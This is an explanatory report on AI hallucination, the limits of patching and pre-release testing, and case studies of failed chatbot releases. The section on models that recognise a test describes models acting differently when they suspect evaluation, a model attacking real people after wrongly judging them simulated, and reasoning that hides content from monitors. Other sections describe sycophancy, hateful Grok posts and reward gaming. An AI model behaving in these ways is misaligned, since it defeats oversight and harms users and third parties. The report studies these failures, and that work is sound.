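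New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach with a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too soon or leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence for later laws. This approach depends on the government receiving that evidence, and the report concludes that California needs fuller information about serious incidents. Belli objects that both SB 53 and the AI Act rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, and even let them decide what counts as harmful behaviour. By contrast, food companies have to meet a legal definition of "safe", and national authorities check that they do.

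California has no safety standard that an advanced model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing from training through deployment, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these proposals, a public authority could halt a release that the developer wanted to continue.

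## The case that patching leaves the cause in place

After a company or regulator halts a model's release, someone must eventually decide whether the repaired model is fit to return. Many critics accept that public use reveals failures and that companies fix much of what users report. But they doubt that these fixes make a model trustworthy, because they think the underlying cause remains and will produce other failures.

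### Plausible answers and true ones

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the problem comes from what language models are built to do. In Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), a podcast conversation, she says that a model predicts a response that a person is likely to accept as good, and that this "has nothing to do with the truth". She borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for saying whatever serves the purpose, true or not. Lying is different because a liar has to care what the truth is in order to hide it. On this view, more feedback makes a chatbot's answers more acceptable to people, and any gain in accuracy is a side effect.

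A large language model (LLM) once falsely connected the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with a pet chicken named Henrietta. In a 2025 post quoted by Mind Matters' *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information*, Marcus guesses that the model had blended him with another Gary, who illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title. He argues that associations between words often lead to the right answer but are "also routinely wrong". A developer could correct the sentence about the chicken without fixing the blending that produced it. In *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over*, Marcus calls hallucinations "absolutely core to how LLMs work" and wants systems based on different ideas. Smith (2026), another long-standing critic, grants that expert trainers improve a model's answers to the prompts they train it on, but objects that they cannot anticipate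 every prompt.

Human feedback tells a developer which answers people judged to be bad, but those judgments can be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the method's solvable problems from limits that no version of it can overcome. Two of those limits are that people cannot evaluate difficult work well and that they can be misled. In one study the paper cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A reward model trained on such judgments learns what people approve of, including confident mistakes.

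Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because the raters could not tell this from a grasp. A second camera might have solved that problem, which Casper and colleagues class as solvable, but it would not help a rater who cannot follow a difficult legal or scientific answer. They conclude that RLHF needs other layers of protection around it, a milder verdict than Marcus's.

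### Why guessing pays

Some of the best support for the sceptics comes from researchers who reject their conclusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain where false statements come from and why they persist after correction. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Pre-training teaches a model patterns. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the rate of false answers after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains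 unseen. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The earlier theory behind this result gives Véliz some unexpected support. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory has no standard of truth beyond the documents. It counts a statement as a fact if the statement belongs to the body of text that the training data came from. By that definition, a model that repeated a mistake from its sources would not be hallucinating.

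Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know". The trouble is how developers grade models. Most of the well-known tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they also give 0 for "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, even the 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

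Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. A guess then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, a slip that the published version corrects.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
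|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost three and declining scored zero, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56, both worse than the zero they would get by declining every question.

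The same reasoning explains why adding one more test may not stop hallucination. A model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other test its developer uses. By contrast, a single test can stop a chatbot from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because no other score depends on the word.

Kalai and colleagues show that the grading rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much of any model's guessing it causes. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so companies do not always follow this incentive.

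### The long tail of repairs

Even with better grading, developers would still have many separate failures to find. Users run into the common ones first. Each repair removes one cause, and the remaining causes are rarer, so they take longer to appear and are harder to reproduce and check.

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, put this into simple mathematics. Suppose a model has M undiscovered failures. In each round of use, one of the M situations comes up at random, and if the model still fails in it, the developer's repair succeeds with probability r. When s failures remain, the chance of removing one in a given round is s × r/M, so the average wait is M/(s × r) rounds. Adding up the waits gives the expected time to fix everything:

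(M/r) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 1,000 failures and repairs that work half the time, this comes to about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 repairs take about 1,400 rounds, while the last one alone takes 2,000. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the collector who needs one last coupon and keeps getting duplicates.

Chang and colleagues propose repairing groups of failures that share a cause. If there are K groups of equal size, and an attempt to fix a whole group succeeds with probability q, the expected time is:

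(K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

If the same 1,000 failures fall into 100 groups of ten, and the harder, general repair succeeds only a quarter of the time, the total falls to about 2,100 rounds.

Chang and colleagues give the example of a fatal 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked firetruck. They suggest that the company patched that scenario but not the general problem of public service vehicles stopped in traffic, since in 2025 a Tesla failed to respond properly to a parked school bus. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they infer the patch from a lack of later reports of firetruck crashes, and the article they cite for 2025 concerns a car that knocked down child-sized dummies.

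The formula's simplifications can make patching look either better or worse than it is. The formula treats every failure as equally common, but in practice some are far rarer than others and take longer to find. It also assumes that no repair undoes an earlier one, though Chang and colleagues note that frequent retraining creates chances for this to happen. On the other hand, it measures the time until *every* failure is gone. In the example above, nine-tenths of the failures are gone after about 4,600 rounds, less than a third of the total. That may be good enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but not for a self-driving car, where a crash may reveal the next fault.

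It is also unclear how to group a chatbot's failures in advance. Car engineers can start from a driver's handbook and official safety guidance, which list conditions that a car must handle. No handbook covers everything people ask a chatbot, and Chang and colleagues list finding all the relevant factors as an open problem even for cars. They accept that patching one failure at a time may be enough when the failures are few, when they share no causes, or when a general repair is far harder. Urgent failures need a quick patch in any case.

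### Predictions that later models overtook

Some sceptics also made forecasts about language models that have held up poorly. In Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he wrote that an Apple study had all but destroyed the idea that such models can reason reliably. AI models have since solved major open problems in mathematics. These successes show that further gains were still possible, but they don't show that a model is reliable where nothing checks its answers, because a computer can check a proof line by line but can't do the same for most things people ask a chatbot.

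Véliz wrote in *What Socrates Can Teach Us About AI* (Time, 2023) that language models "don't know what they don't know". Socrates, in Plato's story, was wise because he recognised the limits of his knowledge. The SimpleQA figures suggest that Véliz's claim is now only partly true. The two OpenAI models gave about the same number of right answers, but the newer one was right on 46% of the questions it attempted and the older one on 24%. The newer model was evidently declining many of the questions it would have got wrong, though it was still wrong on more than half of those it answered.

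At a Harvard panel in April 2026, covered in the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), Véliz said that chatbots are "not truth tracking". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, said on the same panel that they had become much more accurate. Both can be true, because a system can become much more accurate without being designed to track truth. Errors still occur. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

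### Repairs that go deeper

If grading rewards guessing, developers can change it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. This precaution reduced errors but lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%.

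The researchers then wrote the scoring rule into each question. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, the precaution raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. A developer would adopt the precaution based on these scores but reject it based on ordinary accuracy. However, the study did not train any model under the new rules, and users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

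Some repairs also fix far more than the cases that prompted them. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks rather than single letters, which makes letters hard to count. A patch could have taught the model the answer for that word only. Training DeepSeek-R1 to reason in steps dealt with the cause, because the model now spells the word out and checks each letter, and it counts letters reliably in general. Web search can give a model many facts it never learned, but it does not help with miscounting, and the model may still guess if it finds nothing useful.

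A program can avoid hallucinating entirely, so the strongest claim, that hallucination is inevitable, is false as stated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want such a limited chatbot, so what matters is how many questions a system can answer at an acceptable error rate. The acceptable rate depends on the use, since inventing a meaning for an acronym would do little harm but inventing a capacity limit for a lift could kill someone.

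### What would count against the sceptics

Véliz's claim that models are indifferent to truth is hard to refute, because even a very accurate chatbot could be indifferent in Frankfurt's sense. For the same reason, the claim alone is not enough to decide how far to rely on a chatbot. The claims about repairs are easier to test.

After a company repairs a failure, outsiders who have not seen the repair could write new cases that pose the same difficulty in different words and settings. If the failure rate fell as far on the new cases as on the reported ones, the repair would have fixed the cause. To pass this test in the car example, engineers told only about the firetruck would have to produce a car that also stopped for the school bus.

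Testers can check for hallucination by telling a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, then asking it questions its developers have never seen. The model should be right on more than three-quarters of the questions it answers, without declining nearly all of them. The four models in the 2026 study declined more often as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, which counts against the sceptics. But all four scored below zero at the penalty that corresponds to 75% confidence, so they were right on fewer than three-quarters of the questions they answered.

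The long-tail argument would be much weaker if new kinds of serious failure became rarer per million conversations with each release, while people kept finding new uses for the product. Fewer complaints would not be enough to show this, because users report only what they notice.

If ordinary language models passed all these tests, Marcus would be wrong that reliability requires different ideas. He could reply that step-by-step reasoning, web search and external checking programs count as different ideas, so he would need to specify beforehand which additions qualify.

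## Why tests before release miss failures

A repaired chatbot's results on questions its developers have never seen often do not carry over to ordinary use, and when they do not, the test cannot show whether the repair works there. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Test results also differ from real use for older reasons, which apply even to a model that cannot recognise a test.

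### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a chatbot fails in a particular way in a proportion p of conversations. If testers run n conversations, drawn at random from the kind the public will have, their chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one conversation avoids the failure, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n conversations do. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the testers run 10,000 conversations, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. In 100 million real conversations, the failure would happen about 1,000 times.

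If testers see no failures in n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the rate were 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n conversations.

| Test conversations, none with a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations at that rate |
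|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

To make the limit ten times lower, testers need ten times as many conversations, and a person or a program has to check every answer. Testers may not have enough time for this. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said that companies now give them far less time to study a model before its release.

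Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. But a model's answers vary, and a question that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each question is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. This can differ widely between two questions that both got refusals, so a test can provide useful information even if it produced no bad answers.

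The method focuses on the riskiest questions. As the number of questions grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest question in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of those 100,000 questions would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest of the original thousand. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions, then fit a straight line and extend it.

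Researchers tested a forecasting method on questions designed to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their method underestimated the riskiest question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

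The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n questions gets a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This formula is the same as the first, except that each question has its own probability. They found that the total could be high even when no single question was likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

These forecasts require testers to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, and most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The line is based on only ten questions, so an unusual sample can change its slope. The researchers also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models handle billions of questions a day. More testing makes rare failures easier to catch, and forecasting lets testers learn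 more from each test, but neither helps much with a rare failure that nobody has thought to describe.

### Users who differ from the test

All these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. When they don't, there is a distribution shift, meaning that the model receives different inputs in use than it did in testing. If 300,000 test conversations produced no failures but included no teenagers, the rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate for teenagers.

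Personalisation is one source of shift. ChatGPT can store facts about a user, and Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history, but a standard offline test sends each question without any information about the person asking. To see how much this matters, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same 13 prompts to the same models without any user history.

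When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in the offline test but 35% of the time for real users. On one medical question from a well-known benchmark, the models' answers to real users covered all four options, including wrong ones that they had not given in the offline test.

A wider range of recommendations is not a failure, and users may want it. The medical answers are more worrying, but the researchers chose benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently. The models are also old now. Because participants used the companies' apps, some of the difference may come from the apps' built-in instructions rather than personal history.

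The researchers then imitated personalisation by giving the models either past conversations or a user profile before asking 514 benchmark questions. With simulated users, Gemini's score was lower than in any of the offline runs. When GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model in the study, had past conversations to draw on, it gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs on 23% of the questions. But simulation can exaggerate variety, and in the recommendation test, invented profiles produced more of it than the real users did.

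Besides their personal histories, users differ in how they phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their own purposes. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call these differences "user entropy". They argue that standard tests treat them as noise to remove, when they may decide whether a product succeeds. The paper promotes their own project, in which they plan to observe large panels of people using commercial AI systems, but the hostility that BlenderBot 3 met after its launch supports their argument.

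Better tests can reduce the mismatch between test conditions and real use. Wang and colleagues want companies to give researchers realistic user profiles, and Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial. But testers cannot learn from past conversations what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked, or how attackers will adapt to a new model, so they have to guess or wait to find out.

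### Requests that arrive in pieces

Most tests put a complete request into one message, but real users often start with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects models' performance by splitting 600 test instructions into pieces and supplying at most one piece per message.

In one of the problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the chatbot has to work out how long he will take to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and may mention the melting last. A chatbot that answers before learning about the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight of the 20 snowballs melt each hour.

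The researchers used another language model to play the user and simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The tasks included writing code, doing arithmetic and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces over several messages, and performance fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the information was not the main cause of the drop.

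The researchers ran each instruction ten times, which let them separate a model's ability from its reliability. Ability, measured as roughly the best score in ten runs, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but their success on any one attempt was much less predictable.

The models failed mainly because they answered too soon. They guessed at missing details, then relied on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. The two models that reasoned at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer answers, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

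The simulated users revealed their needs one fact at a time, which few people do. But in a smaller test, splitting the request into just two messages made two OpenAI models much less reliable. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they stayed on the subject and always supplied everything the model needed. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations of this kind go worse than their simulations.

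Reminding the model of earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 when it received the whole request at once and 59 when the request came in pieces. Repeating all the earlier information with every new message raised the score to 65. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 77, but software usually cannot predict which message will be the last.

Newer research suggests that training can do more. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method for addressing this greatly reduced the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that even the leading models still had the problem. They trained smaller models to answer a request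 spread over several messages as they would if they saw it all at once. These models recovered 92–100% of their single-message performance.

Developers can find this failure before release by simulating users, which cost Laban and colleagues about $5,000. More single-message tests would never have revealed it. Many existing multi-message tests would have missed it too, because they consist of separate tasks that a model can handle one at a time. Relationships that last for weeks are much harder to simulate, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations with people in distress.

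### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

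A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results only if it changes the model's behaviour, but the error can then be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.04%, which is 25 times too low. Running a million more conversations of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as far from the real rate.

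Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 hides its faults to this extent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) highlights one result from Anthropic's own investigation, which used tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts Anthropic audited, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a significant choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

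Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

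Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real. As their case shows, a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation could make the same mistake after release.

Testers can sometimes tell that a model knows it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this may become harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specific content out of their written reasoning when told to, though AISI did not measure how often they do this in normal use.

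More realistic tests can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, and tools that examine its internal activity can detect some of what it does not write down. Neither is a permanent solution, because a more capable model may notice smaller differences between a test and real use. However, developers can compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it does not, and publish the difference.

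### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A test can be large, realistic and undetected by the model, and still not measure what users need. For example, a program can produce the right output every time and still contain a security hole. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which code-writing systems that scored high on standard tests introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions.

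Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which systems tested well but disappointed in use. Some tests used a convenient substitute for what mattered, such as when developers judged code only by whether it ran correctly. Others measured success too early. For example, a student may finish an exercise faster with a chatbot's help but remember less of it later. Averages also hid failures among particular groups. If a chatbot answers 98% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Welsh, and only 1% of the test questions are in Welsh, its overall score is still almost 98%.

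The collection shows that such failures happen in many fields, but not how often, because the researchers searched specifically for failures. Some of the cases also involve older kinds of software rather than generative AI. The Epic sepsis model, for example, uses patient records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and missed 67% of cases. A medical trial led from Oxford offers more direct evidence that a chatbot's knowledge does not automatically help the people who use it.

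More questions of the same kind would not fix an invalid test. Schwartz and Waters point out that even an exact figure, such as a hallucination rate of 11%, means little unless people know which users and tasks it covers, and whether users notice the errors or pass them on. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring the change in what a person can do:

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

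They calculate this separately for different people and goals. In their invented example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that the assistant scores 89% on a coding benchmark and helps engineers finish tasks 32% faster. A standard review would recommend buying it. Under their proposal, the company would also track groups such as junior and security engineers separately over time, because a tool that saves senior staff an hour might leave junior staff less able to work without it.

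A company can recruit people for such a study before it releases a model. But some effects, such as the gradual loss of a skill, may take months to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

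## What public releases revealed, and whether it could have been known

Several companies have published accounts of releases that went wrong, and reporters and former employees have added to them. These accounts are often detailed enough to judge why a fault reached the public. The company may not have tested for it, tests may have missed it because it was too rare or depended on real use, or someone may have noticed it and the company released the product anyway.

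### Long conversations and odd questions

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine that was built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2023) said that before release it had used "state-of-the-art methods" to identify, measure and reduce possible harms. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of early conversations, reports that the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter, told him that he and his wife did not love each other, and told another reporter that it had watched its developers through their webcams.

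Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of the first week, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. About a week and a half after launch, Microsoft limited each session to five questions, but soon raised the limit to six. User ratings had given little sign of a problem, since 71% of those on Bing's AI answers in the first week were thumbs-up.

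Microsoft concluded that a company could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". It had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, which supports the argument for learning from use. But a limited preview was enough to reveal this, and staff could have asked 15 questions in a row themselves. OpenAI also had relevant experience. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's technology had powered Replika, an app for making chatbot companions, and that many users fell in love with theirs. The Bing failure depended partly on how people used the chatbot, but a longer test conversation might well have exposed it.

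Google has a better claim that some of its failures were too rare to find. In May 2024 it released AI Overviews, summaries that appear above search results, to everyone in the United States. One recommended eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to stick cheese to pizza. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the company had red-teamed the feature, tried samples of typical searches and tested it on part of its real search traffic. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat. One of the few websites to discuss the question had republished satire, and the system summarised it as if it were serious.

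Users drew attention to these answers by posting screenshots on social media, although Google found that many of the screenshots were fake. Within about two weeks of the launch, Google had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. It tried to fix the answers for whole groups of searches rather than one search at a time.

This kind of failure was familiar to Google, which acknowledged that misread questions and subjects with little reliable information also caused trouble in its other search features. Testers who knew this could have searched for subjects on which the web offered mostly jokes, though they could not have been expected to think of individual questions as rare as the one about rocks. Google had also already seen errors during months of trials.

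Google also reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the different searches where they appeared. At that rate, a billion such searches would produce up to about 140 violations. The figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it does not measure how often the summaries were merely wrong.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. In about a year, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes. For the April update, engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that one version, called HH internally, did best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to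 come back each day. The offline evaluations also generally looked good.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI later wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about the fault that users later found. The company had no sycophancy evaluation to settle the matter, and it launched HH based on the A/B test.

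OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about ChatGPT's extravagant praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the model sometimes fuelled people's anger or encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

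OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had made the model more sycophantic when combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

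The A/B test did not reveal the problem even though it had put HH in front of real users. It recorded which answers people preferred and whether they came back, whereas after launch, users explained in their complaints what was wrong. OpenAI might have learned the same thing by asking some of its trial users to describe the model.

There had been many warnings about sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet added that work to the release process. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities,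 wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests".

The rollback corrected only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI removed the worst version within five days, but did not make a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default until August.

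OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and build better measures of whether a model followed the Model Spec. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

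### Grok copies its surroundings

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X, so its worst answers are easy to notice. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The hateful posts continued for 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025).

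xAI apologised that Friday and blamed a recent update. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that, by the company's account, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt. It made Grok copy the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

It is unclear what tests xAI ran on the update, but testing could have exposed this failure before the public release. X has plenty of extremist posts, and a tester could have shown Grok a few and read its replies. Microsoft had reported more than two years earlier that Bing's chatbot picked up the tone of the people it talked to. Czopek's article covers the episode as one of four in which Grok posted false or offensive things, though xAI called it an isolated incident.

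### Faults that passed serious testing

Anthropic has described failures that are harder to blame on careless testing. In early 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, had become worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic knew at launch | What it learned later |
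|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Answers were slightly worse but much faster | Users preferred better answers |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use had found no fault | A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step |
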